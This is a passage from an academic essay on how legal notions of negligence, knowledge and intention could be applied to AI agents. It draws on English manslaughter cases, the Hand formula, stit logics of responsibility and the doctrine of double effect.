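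Judging an agent by the true rate has the opposite defect, because it can mean condemning the agent for something that nobody could have discovered. The rate also depends on which group is counted. Megan Lee, a fifteen-year-old with a nut allergy, died after eating a takeaway meal. Her doctors had not thought her at risk of a severe reaction. A lawyer for Mohammed Kuddus, who ran the restaurant, argued that the jury should have considered whether she in particular had been in serious danger. The Court of Appeal held instead that, if the existence of the danger was in dispute, the jury should consider the danger to people with nut allergies as a class, because the restaurant had no access to her medical history.

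English law combines two rows of the table. There must have been an actual serious and obvious risk of death since, as the court put it, "you cannot foresee something that does not exist". A reasonably prudent person who knew what the defendant knew must also have been able to foresee that risk. An agent that skips a precaution against a nonexistent danger therefore does not commit this offence, however strong its evidence for the danger.

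The second requirement decided the appeal. Megan's friend had typed "Nuts, prawns" into the comments box of the online order. According to Crimeline's *Mohammed Kuddas [2019] EWCA Crim 837; [2019] 2 Cr App R 16*, a colleague, Harun Rashid, saw the comment, but the trial judge's directions attributed this knowledge to Kuddus as well. The appeal judges overturned his conviction, finding that he "knew nothing of the allergy which she had declared" (ITV News, *Judges quash 'unsafe' conviction of takeaway boss jailed over death of schoolgirl*, 2019). A log that pooled the information of several cooperating software agents would make the same mistake easy, because one agent may read a warning and another may fill the order without having seen it.

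### Small risks taken many times

A risk of 0.1 per cent sounds small for one injection. If the robot gives a thousand injections and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one severe reaction is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If each injection independently has a one in a thousand chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in ten thousand injections is above 99.99 per cent. With software, the harms may not be independent, because copies of a program share its flaws and may all go wrong on the same day. The harms would then come in clusters, although the expected number would still be one per thousand injections.

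Under the Hand formula, repetition can justify a precaution that is paid for once, but not one that costs the same each time, because the total cost of the latter grows in proportion to the expected harm. In the second row of the table, the expected harm is £40 per patient, so a £50 test is not worth doing. Over a thousand patients, the expected harm is £40,000. If an engineer could remove the risk by spending £10,000 on restoring the deleted allergies, it would be careless not to do so, even though every injection passes the formula. No single trace contains the number of patients, so a check on one injection at a time cannot detect this carelessness.

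The size of the risk thus depends on whether the conduct in question is one injection or the decision to use the robot throughout a hospital. The person who makes that decision can be practically certain that somebody will be harmed, which is how the *Model Penal Code* defines knowledge of a result. Read literally, that definition would mean that anyone who runs a large vaccination programme knowingly causes its rare fatal reactions. Calculating the risk does not settle which unit of conduct to assess, so lawyers need some principle for choosing it.

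### The duty to find out

Whether the robot should have opened the incident register is itself a question about precautions. Suppose that reading it costs £5 in delay, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that it shows the rate of one in a thousand. The robot would then test the patient, gaining £200 in expected safety for £50. Otherwise the register would confirm that no test is needed. Looking is worth

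0.05 × (200 − 50) = £7.50

on average, which exceeds the £5 cost, so a reasonable agent would look. If the chance were one in fifty, looking would be worth only £3, and the robot could reasonably carry on. An agent therefore doesn't have to investigate everything it cannot rule out.

An agent is *culpably ignorant* if it lacks information because it did not make an inquiry it should have made. The robot may be acting sensibly on what it has read by the time of the injection, but it was at fault earlier, when it did not open the register.

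English criminal law is reluctant to judge people who failed to check something by what a proper check would have shown them. In *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), an optometrist had examined a seven-year-old boy and recorded no concerns. Photographs from that day showed a swollen optic nerve, which should have led any competent optometrist to refer him urgently. He died five months later from a build-up of fluid in the brain that surgeons could have treated. Optometrists have a statutory duty to examine the inside of the eye, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a jury could consider what Rose would have known if she had done so properly. The Law Gazette reports that the court ruled the jury could not, and quashed her conviction for manslaughter. Stern (2017), her barrister, quotes the court's worry that professionals would otherwise be guilty of manslaughter for omitting routine tests,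 even when nothing had suggested an obvious risk of death.

The Court of Appeal took a different view of Andrew Winterton, a site manager whom a jury convicted of manslaughter after a trench collapsed and killed a labourer. The trench was about two metres deep, with vertical, unsupported sides. Winterton visited the site daily but said he had never seen the trench in that state. In *Winterton v R*, Macur (2018) distinguished him from the optometrist, Rose, because the danger "was or should have been apparent to anybody". Winterton only had to look at the trench to discover the danger, but Rose would have had to examine the eye properly.

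This distinction is hard to apply to software. An agent that has loaded a patient's whole file may already have a warning on page 300 in its memory, but may still need to search for it. Lawyers could disagree about whether this is more like the trench or the unexamined eye.

A rule like the one in *Rose* also gives owners a reason not to study their systems too closely, since they can foresee less if they learn less, although wilful blindness is harder to excuse. Civil law weakens this incentive. The Court of Appeal was careful not to cast doubt on the restaurant company's liability to pay damages for Megan Lee's death, because a civil claim does not require a foreseeable risk of *death*.

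If an inquiry leaves a record, a trace-based check can enforce the duty to make it. In Rose's case it left none, because the software that displayed the photographs did not log when anyone opened them. The earlier lapse may also occur before the run begins. For example, an engineer might forget in March to add a new drug to the robot's list of penicillins, while the log of an injection in June starts when the robot enters the room.

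### Listing the precautions

Negligence might seem the mental element best suited to trace-based checks, because nobody has to discover what the agent wanted. A designer could work out what a reasonable agent would do, list the required actions, and check the log for each one.

The evidence about Winterton's trench shows how well this can work. A civil engineer told the jury that the sides should have sloped back at 45 degrees. A trench two metres deep and 0.6 metres wide at the bottom would then have been 4.6 metres wide at the top. A program with those measurements could have flagged the trench before anyone entered it. A rule could also require the care robot to open the incident register before giving penicillin. Lawmakers and professional bodies have written many lists of such rules, often after accidents.

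The same engineer also said that no work should start until a competent person "who fully understands the dangers" had inspected the supports. A log entry can show that somebody inspected them, but not whether that person understood the dangers, which is another question about a mental state.

Hand introduced his formula to explain why a list would not settle his case. He reviewed a century of decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule about when one must be on board. The danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, he wrote, but "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He decided only that this owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the man had an excuse for being away, and left open whether the same was true at night. A programmer writing a complete rule would have had to decide in advance whether a bargee was required at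 night and which excuses were acceptable.

Following a list of precautions is not always the same as taking reasonable care. A robot might skip the incident register because the patient will die within a minute without the drug, and a strict check would flag this sensible decision. A robot might also follow every rule and still be careless. The Court of Appeal noted that food-safety legislation helps to determine what steps one can reasonably expect of a restaurateur, but does not by itself define the duty to a particular customer. Once a customer declares an allergy, for example, the restaurant may need a system for keeping that allergen out of her food, or must warn her that it can't.

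Hazards that the designer did not anticipate when listing the robot's precautions are harder to handle. Suppose the robot parks beside a patient's bed while it waits for a test result, and its warm casing slowly melts her oxygen tube. A nurse who smelled burning plastic would move the robot without needing a rule about tubes. The designer can add a rule after the accident, or end the original list with a requirement to "take any other reasonable precaution". That requirement would cover the tube, but a program could apply it only if it could already tell what was reasonable.

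Listing required precautions works best for familiar hazards with settled remedies. It turns a norm against negligence into strict liability for omitting particular actions. This is often worthwhile, because an agent can follow specific instructions more reliably than an instruction to be careful. However, an auditor who confirms that the agent completed every item has not established that it took reasonable care.

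### A reasonable algorithm

The standard could be another agent instead of a list. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues that once a computer does a job at least as safely as a person, courts should judge its conduct under negligence law, as they would a person's, rather than under the strict liability that usually covers defective products. If computers become reliably safer than people, he would judge people by the standard of a reasonable computer.

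A reference program is attractive for compliance checks because an auditor can run it on the same inputs as the agent under examination. If the robot gave penicillin where the reference program would have tested for an allergy, the check flags it. The auditor could then compute the function S, which no log contains.

Choosing the reference program is difficult. If it is the typical program on the market, an entire industry can share a dangerous habit and still count as reasonable. Courts do not always accept this defence from people. Hand cites an 1843 decision that held a schooner liable for damage in Provincetown Harbor because its owners had left nobody aboard in a gale, although leaving ships unattended was the custom there. If the reference is instead the safest program, every other program counts as careless whenever it does worse, even if its makers could not have matched the safest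 one at any sensible cost.

Averages can also hide careless acts. Suppose an automated car has half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, but occasionally steers into a stationary lorry that any sober person would have avoided. Its overall record is safer than a reasonable driver's, even though its driving on those occasions falls far below the standard. Negligence law ordinarily looks at the particular act, so a surgeon with an excellent record can still be negligent in a single operation. Yet a manufacturer whose car had to match people in every situation might never release one that would save lives overall.

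The Hand formula suggests that the standard of care should vary with how easily an agent can take a precaution. Reading a 400-page medical file might take a nurse half a day, but a language model could do it in seconds, so the burden of precaution (B) is far smaller for the model, and a reasonable model would read the whole file. The nurse, however, can see at a glance that a patient looks worse than yesterday. A single standard for both would be too low for each on the tasks they do well.

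### Foreseeing what a learning system will do

Some lawyers doubt that foreseeability can serve as a test of fault as it usually does when a system has learned its behaviour. Engineers use machine learning for tasks that they can't reduce to explicit rules, so they often can't predict what the system will do in a new situation. The owner of a car with worn brakes can easily imagine how it might kill someone, but the owner of an automated car has no reason to imagine that sunlight reflected from a rooftop will confuse it for half a second. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a pet robot that learns to gallop to save its battery, and then runs into a child.

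Whether the collision was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. The robot's designers did not expect it to gallop, but they could have foreseen that a robot free to change its way of moving might hurt a child, and they certainly knew that something could go wrong. Hardly any harm from a learning system will count as foreseeable if the law requires foresight of the precise mechanism, but if a vague awareness that machines fail is enough, every harm will count and negligence will in effect become strict liability.

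In the barge and restaurant cases, the courts took a position between these extremes. For Hand, it was enough that somebody might moor a barge without adequate care in a harbour full of wartime traffic. The owner did not have to predict that two particular men would leave the *Anna C* badly moored that afternoon. The Court of Appeal likewise looked at the danger to people with nut allergies, without requiring anyone to predict Megan Lee's reaction. On this approach, a developer whose tests show one collision with a child in every thousand hours can foresee more collisions and estimate P, even if she does not understand why her robot gallops.

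Her estimate may be poor if the robot keeps learning after release, or if families use it in places unlike her laboratory. Not knowing the mechanism also makes it harder to choose a precaution. She cannot forbid galloping before she knows the robot will gallop, so she has to rely on general measures, such as limiting its speed or asking a parent to supervise it. A speed limit reduces the harm from many kinds of collision, including ones she has not thought of. Supervision may achieve much less, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and a parent may have only a second to react.

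## Logics that combine action, knowledge, intention and duty

Judging what an agent did usually involves asking what else it could have done. The developer of the galloping robot is at fault only if she could have taken some precaution, but a trace contains only what happened. Philosophers have developed a family of logics, called *stit* (from "sees to it that"), whose models also contain the options the agent did not take. Logicians have since added operators for knowledge, duty and intention, partly to define the mental elements of criminal law.

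### Choices and histories

A stit model is a tree whose points are *moments*. A complete path through the tree is a *history*, one way the world might develop from beginning to end. Many histories can pass through the same moment, with the same past but different futures.

At each moment, an agent's available actions divide these histories into groups, with each history in exactly one group (a *partition*). By acting, the agent narrows the future to one group. Which history in that group comes about depends on chance and on other agents.

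Suppose the care robot is at the bedside of a patient who is allergic to penicillin. It can give her penicillin or withhold it. At the same moment, a nurse can leave the room or stay, and if she stays she can treat a reaction.

| History | Robot | Nurse | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | Gives penicillin | Leaves | Has a reaction and dies |
| *h*₂ | Gives penicillin | Stays | Has a reaction and survives |
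| *h*₃ | Withholds it | Leaves | Has no reaction |
| *h*₄ | Withholds it | Stays | Has no reaction |

The robot's choices are {*h*₁, *h*₂} and {*h*₃, *h*₄}, while the nurse's are {*h*₁, *h*₃} and {*h*₂, *h*₄}. Write [α]φ for "agent α sees to it that φ". The truth condition is:

[α]φ holds at moment *m* in history *h* exactly when φ holds at *m* in every history that belongs to the same choice of α as *h*.

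Suppose *h*₁ is what happens. The robot sees to it that the patient has a reaction, because she has one in both *h*₁ and *h*₂. It does not see to it that she dies, because it acts the same way in *h*₂ and she survives. The nurse does not see to it that she dies either, because the patient survives in *h*₃, so only the robot and the nurse together see to it that she dies.

A log of this run would contain only *h*₁, but the model contains all four histories, and two more operators refer to them. □φ means that φ holds in every history through the moment, whatever anyone does, and ◇φ means that φ holds in at least one. The formula ◇[robot]¬*reaction* is true in *h*₁ because the robot could have withheld the penicillin. A log of *h*₁ cannot establish this, so someone has to supply the tree of possible histories.

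An agent "sees to it that" something happens only if the agent's action guarantees it. A marksman who kills an enemy from a mile away with a lucky shot has not seen to it that the enemy dies, because the same shot could have missed. To hold the marksman responsible, a logician has to describe his action as a failure to prevent the death, meaning that the enemy died and the marksman could have acted in a way that ensured the enemy didn't die from a shot.

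### Acting knowingly

Logicians add knowledge by linking the situations that an agent cannot tell apart. As in the definition based on runs, the agent knows whatever is true in all the situations linked to the current one. In stit models a situation is a moment paired with a history, so the model can represent what an agent knows about its own current action. The formula K[α]φ means that α *knowingly* sees to it that φ.

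Suppose the patient's record is blank. The robot then can't distinguish *m* from a moment *m*′ that is the same except that the patient has no allergy. It knows that it is giving penicillin, but at *m*′ this would cause no reaction. In *h*₁ the robot therefore sees to it that she has a reaction, but not knowingly. If the record shows the allergy, the robot can rule out *m*′, and it knowingly causes the reaction. It does not knowingly cause her death in either case, since it doesn't know whether the nurse will stay.

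### Broersen's modes of mens rea

Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of ‘Mens Rea’*, uses these operators to define a separate kind of obligation for each of several levels of culpability in American law. (The *Journal of Applied Logic* published a later version in 2011.) Let V be a proposition that is true when the agent has committed a violation, and write [a]φ for "*a* sees to it that φ at the next moment". Agent *a* is obliged to see to it that φ if

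□(¬[a]φ → [a]V),

which means that every available choice that fails to ensure φ ensures a violation. Broersen obtains the other kinds of obligation by changing the condition before the arrow. Suppose that φ is "the patient is unharmed".

| Mode | Condition for a violation | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | ¬[a]φ | Fails to ensure that she is unharmed |
| Strict liability, weaker version | [a]¬φ | Ensures that she is harmed |
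| Recklessly | ¬K[a]φ | Fails to knowingly ensure that she is unharmed |
| Between recklessly and knowingly | K¬[a]φ | Knows that it is not ensuring that she is unharmed |
| Knowingly | K[a]¬φ | Knowingly ensures that she is harmed |

The condition for "knowingly" gives the expected results if the reaction counts as harm. A robot that has read about the allergy violates the obligation by giving penicillin, and a robot that was given a blank record does not.

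The condition for "recklessly" is less successful. Broersen describes a reckless agent as one that knows its action does not exclude an unlawful outcome. But the formula also covers a driver who never thinks of pedestrians. She does not know that the crossing is clear, and in this logic an agent that does not know something always knows that it does not know it. She therefore counts as aware that she might kill somebody, although under the *Model Penal Code* her lack of awareness makes her negligent rather than reckless. The condition also leaves out the size of the risk and any justification for taking it. A surgeon never knows for certain that her patient will come to no harm, so every operation would violate the obligation.

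The formulas also reverse the relation between recklessness and strict liability in criminal law, where strict liability covers more people. Broersen notes that the recklessness obligation implies the strict one, since an agent can't knowingly ensure something without ensuring it. Anyone who breaches the strict obligation therefore breaches the recklessness obligation too, but a robot breaches only the recklessness obligation if it gives penicillin to a patient with a blank record who turns out to have no allergy. Broersen's formula is closer to a duty not to endanger patients than to an offence of recklessly harming them.

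In his 2010 revision, Broersen describes the reckless agent as having taken a risk that led to an unlawful outcome. Adding the harm itself to the condition to match this description would make every harmful act count as reckless, so recklessness would be no different from strict liability. This is because an agent can know only what is true. If the patient was harmed, the robot cannot have known that it was keeping her safe.

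Broersen treats negligence as a variety of strict liability, because the agent is liable whatever it knew. The only difference he sees is that people can debate what a normal person would foresee, and therefore whether strict liability should apply. On this view, the reasonable person standard helps to decide which norms to adopt but plays no part in applying them. A stit model can represent one aspect of negligence, an earlier failure to inquire. If the robot could have opened a fuller record a minute earlier, the tree contains a branch where it did and could then tell the two moments apart. But the model does not determine whether the robot should have taken that branch.

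Broersen leaves purpose for future work, but he does discuss the *actus reus*. In one example, a man thrown off a building lands on a passer-by and kills him. The man knows what is about to happen but has no alternative, so he does not act voluntarily. In another, a train passenger who doesn't know he has a deadly infection sits next to a stranger and infects him. This passenger could have sat elsewhere, but Broersen holds that he has not committed an *actus reus* either, and builds knowledge into two of his definitions of a deliberate act. Most lawyers would instead say that the passenger did the act but lacked the mental element. The difference matters for strict liability, because if the *actus reus* requires knowledge of the consequences, even a strict offence requires it.

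### Knowledge before, during and after acting

An agent's knowledge can change as it acts and as it learns what others have done. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, distinguish four kinds of knowledge using an example with two linked bombs, L and B. Luther and Benji must each cut a wire at the same moment, one on each bomb. The right wires depend on which detonators their colleague Ethan has made safe, and they can't ask him because their radios have failed. Ethan has made only B's detonator safe. Luther and Benji both cut the red wire, which is statistically their best option, and bomb L explodes.

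In another version of the story, Luther has found out what Ethan did and is secretly working for the terrorists. He cuts the same red wire so that L will explode. A log of who cut which wire would be the same in both versions.

In the formulas below, X means "at the next moment", Y means "at the previous moment", and [*all*] means that all the agents together see to something.

| Kind of knowledge | Formula | Meaning | What the treacherous Luther knows |
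|---|---|---|---|
| Before acting (*ex ante*) | □K□Xφ | Whatever the agent chooses, it knows that φ is already settled | Ethan made only B's detonator safe |
| While acting (*ex interim*) | K[α]Xφ | The agent knows that its own choice ensures φ | L will explode |
| After acting (*ex post*) | XKY[*all*]Xφ | Once everybody has acted, the agent knows that together they ensured φ | A bomb has exploded |
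| Know-how | □K◇K[α]Xφ | The agent knows in advance that it has some way of knowingly ensuring φ | How to set off a bomb |

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen would excuse the honest Luther, who knows that a bomb has exploded only after it goes off, and hold the treacherous Luther morally responsible. They also prove that whatever an agent knows before acting, it still knows during and after the action.

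The legal term "knowingly" corresponds to knowledge while acting. A report that an agent writes after the event is evidence of what it knows by then, which may be much more than it knew when it acted. If the care robot records that the patient has reacted to penicillin, the record shows little about what the robot knew when it gave her the drug.

Some earlier logics assumed that agents always know which action they are performing. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen drop this assumption, so they can represent an agent who makes a detonator safe without knowing which bomb it belongs to. A robot might give an injection without knowing what is in the syringe. Lacking know-how can also be an excuse. A doctor ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but we would normally excuse someone who did not know how.

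### Objective and subjective oughts

Broersen's obligations use a proposition V whose truth somebody has to stipulate. Other stit logics derive duties from the value of outcomes, an approach that *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) traces to utilitarianism. In these logics, each history has a number for how good it is, and an agent ought to see to it that φ if each of its best available actions results in φ.

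The philosopher John Horty, who developed this approach, devised three puzzles to show that it goes wrong when agents lack information. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes them. In one, a coin is hidden on a table, and the agent may bet on which side is up.

| Action | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | €10 | €0 |
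| Bet on tails | €0 | €10 |
| Don't bet | €5 | €5 |

The best action is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads and on tails if it shows tails. Either way, the best action is a bet, so the agent knows that it ought to gamble. This is strange advice for an agent that doesn't know which bet to place and may end up with nothing.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen resolve the puzzle by distinguishing two senses of "ought". The *objective* ought, written ⊙, depends on how the actions compare as things actually stand. The *subjective* ought, written ⊙ₛ, depends on how they compare across every moment that the agent can't tell apart. One action is subjectively better than another only if it is at least as good as the other at all of these moments, and the other is not at least as good as it at all of them.

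Betting on heads is better than not betting if the coin shows heads, and worse if it shows tails. The same goes for every other pair of actions, so no action is subjectively better than another. The agent objectively ought to gamble, but has no subjective duty to gamble or to refrain.

If refraining also paid €10, it would be at least as good as either bet wherever the coin lay, so the agent would have a subjective duty not to gamble. The agent would have no objective duty to refrain, because a correct bet would pay just as much.

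An agent always knows its subjective duties and can knowingly fulfil them. Neither is necessarily true of its objective duties. For example, if only a correct bet pays anything, the agent objectively ought to win but doesn't know how. An auditor who judged an AI agent by objective duties alone would often condemn it for failing to guess correctly.

### What probabilities add

The subjective ought gives no guidance when each action might turn out worse than another, as happens in most practical decisions. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of heads would get €9 on average by betting on heads and only €5 by not betting, but the subjective ought does not take these averages into account.

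*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) therefore gives agents probabilities and adds a "doxastic" ought, under which an agent should do what has the highest expected value by its own estimates. Its example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery and has eaten an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong about this. The anaesthetist gives an anaesthetic that is safe only on an empty stomach, and the patient dies.

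They give a value of 1 to anaesthetising a patient who has fasted, −1 to anaesthetising one who has eaten, and 0 to withholding the anaesthetic. If *p* is the anaesthetist's probability that the patient has fasted, the expected value of giving the drug is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

This is greater than 0 whenever *p* is more than one half. She objectively ought to have withheld the drug, since the patient had eaten. She had no subjective duty either way, because each action was better in one of the two cases she couldn't rule out. But if she trusted the chart, she doxastically ought to have given the drug, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen consider this a good reason to excuse her.

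The verdict depends heavily on the values. With these values, she ought to give the drug even if she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it will kill the patient. If the death had a value of −1,000, she would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure that the patient had fasted. The verdict also depends on her own probabilities, so an anaesthetist who never looked at the chart but felt sure that the patient had fasted would have the same doxastic duty.

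### A logic of responsibility

Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, combines the operators □, [α], K, ⊙ and ⊙ₛ with a new one, I, for intention. He motivates the logic with a murder trial in Texas, in which a driver has run over a traffic officer at a school crossing and the judge needs exact definitions of criminal responsibility. (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, had outlined a forerunner that also covers belief.)

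The logic has three categories of responsibility. An agent is *causally* responsible for what it brings about, *informationally* responsible for what it brings about knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible for what it brings about knowingly and intentionally. Each category has an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions.

| Category | Active form | Passive form |
|---|---|---|
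| Causal | [α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ |
| Informational | K[α]φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ |
| Motivational | K[α]φ ∧ I[α]φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[α]¬φ ∧ I¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ |

Suppose the care robot has read about the allergy but gives penicillin anyway, and the nurse leaves. The robot is informationally responsible for the reaction in the active form, because it knowingly caused the reaction and could knowingly have prevented it. It is also informationally responsible for the death, but only in the passive form. The patient died, the robot knew it was not ensuring her survival, and it could have ensured it by withholding the drug.

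Blame also depends on what the agent ought to have done. Ramírez Abarca ranks it highest when the agent had both an objective and a subjective duty to prevent the result, then when it had only a subjective duty, and then when it had only an objective one. If *d* is "the patient dies", the most blameworthy way of actively causing her death is

K[α]*d* ∧ I[α]*d* ∧ ◇K[α]¬*d* ∧ ⊙¬*d* ∧ ⊙ₛ¬*d*.

The agent killed her knowingly and intentionally. It could knowingly have kept her alive, and it ought to have done so both given the facts and given what it knew. If I[α]*d* is false and the rest is true, the agent killed her knowingly but not intentionally.

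The clause ◇K[α]¬*d* excuses some agents who deserve blame. Suppose a poisoner's victim was already so ill that he might have died that night anyway. The poisoner had no available action that would have ensured the victim's survival, so he is not responsible for the death in any of the three categories. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that his conditions lead to "leniency on blameworthy agents", and says he chose them mainly because they simplify the relation between the active and passive forms. The poisoner would count as responsible under a weaker clause that required only that he could have refrained from ensuring the death.

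### Why foreseen side effects come out as intended

Before choosing, an agent considers a set of situations possible, including those that would follow from each of its options. In Ramírez Abarca's logic, the agent's intentions are non-empty subsets of this set. Any two of these subsets overlap, so its intentions can't conflict. The agent intends φ if φ is true throughout at least one of them.

Consider the man who puts a bomb on an aircraft for the insurance money. He intends the payout, so one of his intention sets contains only situations in which he is paid. Suppose he knows in advance that he will be paid only if the passengers die. Every situation he considers possible in which he is paid is then one in which they die. The intention set lies inside what he considers possible, so the passengers die throughout it too. According to the definition, he intends their deaths. In general,

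I*p* ∧ □K(*p* → *q*) → I*q*.

Criminal lawyers would say that he has direct intent as to the payout and only oblique intent as to the deaths. The logic treats both as intended, which makes little difference in a murder trial but matters for offences that require a purpose. Suppose the quoting agent is an honest market maker and knows that it can't make a profit in the next hour without cancelling some stale offers. Under this logic, if it intends to make a profit, it also intends to cancel offers, which would make it guilty of spoofing.

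Direct and oblique intent do not merge in every case. If the bomber could also have raised the money by selling his house, his intention set might contain every situation in which he gets the money, including some in which nobody dies. With that set, he does not intend the deaths, even if he chooses the bomb. It would be odd if having a harmless alternative made his crime less serious. A modeller could avoid this result by adding an intention to set off the bomb, but the deaths would then count as intended again.

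The bomber can also intend the payment without intending the deaths if he thinks the passengers might just possibly survive, because an intention set could then include a situation in which he is paid and they live. But then he doesn't *know* that they will die either, so he isn't informationally responsible in the active form. In this logic, a practically certain result may therefore be neither known nor intended.

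Recklessness can also become indistinguishable from intention. Suppose the man who fires a revolver at his friend for fun, with one chamber loaded, kills him, and that spinning the cylinder and firing count as a single choice. He intends to fire, and he knows in advance that firing does not ensure his friend's survival. By the same reasoning as before, he intends not to ensure it. The passive form of motivational responsibility requires no further intention, and he meets its other conditions because he could have put the gun down. This puts him in the same category as the distant marksman, who wanted to kill.

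Ramírez Abarca does not discuss side effects in the paper. A defence of the clause would fit in his doctoral thesis (*Logics of Responsibility*, 2023), which treats intention more fully and has a chapter on how knowledge and intentionality interact.

The merging follows from two principles of the logic: agents intend whatever they know in advance to be inevitable, and they intend whatever follows from their intentions by an implication they also intend. A repair has to give up at least one of these principles.

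A logician could require an intention set to match the intended result exactly. If the passengers might also die without the insurer paying, the deaths and the payout are true in different sets of situations, and the bomber could intend the payout alone. But intending one would still mean intending the other if he thought that neither would happen without the other.

Alternatively, intention sets could include situations that the agent considers impossible, such as a payout in which everyone survives. This resembles the method of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who guarantee the payout in a causal model and leave the deaths to depend on the bomb. A logician who took this approach would have to drop the principle about inevitable facts and specify which impossible situations an agent's intentions contain. It is not clear what evidence could settle which situations to include.

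### Using these logics on AI agents

For a program to reason in one of these logics, the logic's proof rules must be *sound*, meaning they prove only valid formulas, and preferably *complete*, meaning they prove all valid formulas. A logic is *decidable* if a program can always determine in finite time whether a formula is valid.

Decidability results vary among these logics. Broersen calls the standard multi-agent stit logics undecidable, and gives this as one reason for letting actions take effect at the next moment. He seems to mean logics that cover groups, since Ming Xu had published a decidability result in 1994 for a logic with several individual agents. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen report that their logic of beliefs and expected utility is sound, complete and decidable.

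Ramírez Abarca proves that the 2023 logic of responsibility is sound but leaves its completeness open. He proves completeness for a variant that gives each history two values, one for objective duties and one for subjective duties, and omits the rule that the two kinds of duty never conflict. He lists decidability, complexity and implementation as future work.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen report that in 2005 Arkoudas and colleagues implemented Horty's original logic of duty in the interactive theorem prover ATHENA. That logic had no operators for knowledge or intention.

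An auditor with a finite model can judge a single run without a theorem prover. A program can go through the histories and check whether each formula is true, as one can do by hand for the robot and the nurse. Building the model is harder, because somebody has to supply the tree of choices, the links between situations that the agent can't tell apart, the intention sets and the value of each history.

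A designer can take much of this from the code of a hand-written planning program. The code lists the options, the program's memory determines which situations it can distinguish, and its stored goal suggests an intention set.

For a trained neural network, it is unclear even which actions count as choices. A network run with fixed settings normally gives the same output for the same input. If its choices were only the actions it could actually produce, it would never have an alternative, so ◇[α]¬φ would be false for everything it brought about and it would never be responsible for anything. The modeller therefore has to count every action the network's interface allows, such as withholding the penicillin, even if the network would never select it in that situation. This convention is reasonable, but it means that adding an option to the interface can make the network responsible for something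 it was not responsible for before.

The modeller could link two situations whenever the network receives the same input in both, but the network would then count as logically omniscient. No comparable rule exists for the intention sets, which the logic takes as given. An engineer who gave the decoy agent the quoting agent's intention sets could validly prove that the decoy agent had never intended to cancel an order as a means of misleading anyone.

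## Can an objective standard replace the mental element?

If nobody can establish what an AI agent intended, a lawmaker might prefer rules that do not mention intention. How much would be lost by leaving intention out depends partly on the older moral question of whether an intention can make an act wrong or only give us reason to think worse of the person who acts.

### Whether intention can make an act wrong

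The *doctrine of double effect*, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. In the usual version, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not a means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

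Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two wartime pilots. The terror bomber kills a hundred civilians so that the survivors will press their government to surrender. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill a hundred civilians living next door. Suppose both raids shorten the war by a month. Many people think the first pilot commits murder but the second may be justified. The deaths and benefits are the same, so defenders of the doctrine conclude that the difference lies in what the pilots intend.

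Thomas Nagel argued that this matters because someone who aims at an evil lets it guide what he does. If the civilians move to a shelter across town, the terror bomber has to follow them, while the tactical bomber still flies to the factory and may be relieved that the houses are empty. Warren Quinn added that the terror bomber makes use of his victims, whereas the tactical bomber gains nothing from their being there.

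However, the doctrine gives strange advice. Suppose a dying man needs a dose of morphine that will relieve his pain but may shorten his life, and the only doctor available hates him and hopes the dose will kill him sooner. If intention determines what she may do, she should apparently leave him in pain, although a kinder doctor would give him the same injection. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued from cases like this that a bad intention reflects on the doctor but doesn't affect whether she may give the drug. Thomson thought it would be equally odd for a pilot to decide whether he may bomb a factory by examining his own motives.

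T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), explains the moral difference between the two pilots' raids without appealing to their intentions. Killing civilians needs a justification, which destroying a military target can supply but frightening the survivors cannot. The terror bomber has no military target below him, so his raid is wrong whatever he is thinking. If there were a munitions factory below him, the raid might be permissible even if he flew it out of hatred.

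Deceptive promises are harder for Thomson and Scanlon. Two people each borrow £100 from a friend and promise to repay it on Friday. The first means it, while the second plans to disappear but wins a lottery on Thursday and repays the money after all. Both said the same words and repaid the same sum, yet the second wronged her friend. Scanlon can accept this because he allows intention to matter *derivatively*. A promise assures the lender of what the borrower intends, so the second borrower's intention is a fact she misrepresented, much as a car dealer might misrepresent a car's mileage.

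This explanation does not extend easily to cases where nobody has given an assurance. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of her race seems to act wrongly even if he could properly have rejected her for her low income. Scanlon could reply that the rejection is wrong because it expresses an insult. But if the insult depends on the landlord's reason, his reason has made an otherwise acceptable rejection wrong, which is close to what defenders of double effect believe.

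If they are right, a compliance check with perfect information about a raid's target and casualties might still be unable to determine whether the raid was permissible. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, such a check could often reach a verdict from the facts alone. For the care robot, it could test whether the patient needed the morphine and whether the dose was suitable. The robot's aims would still matter to the hospital, because a robot trying to kill the patient might give a larger dose tomorrow, but they would not affect the verdict on today's injection.

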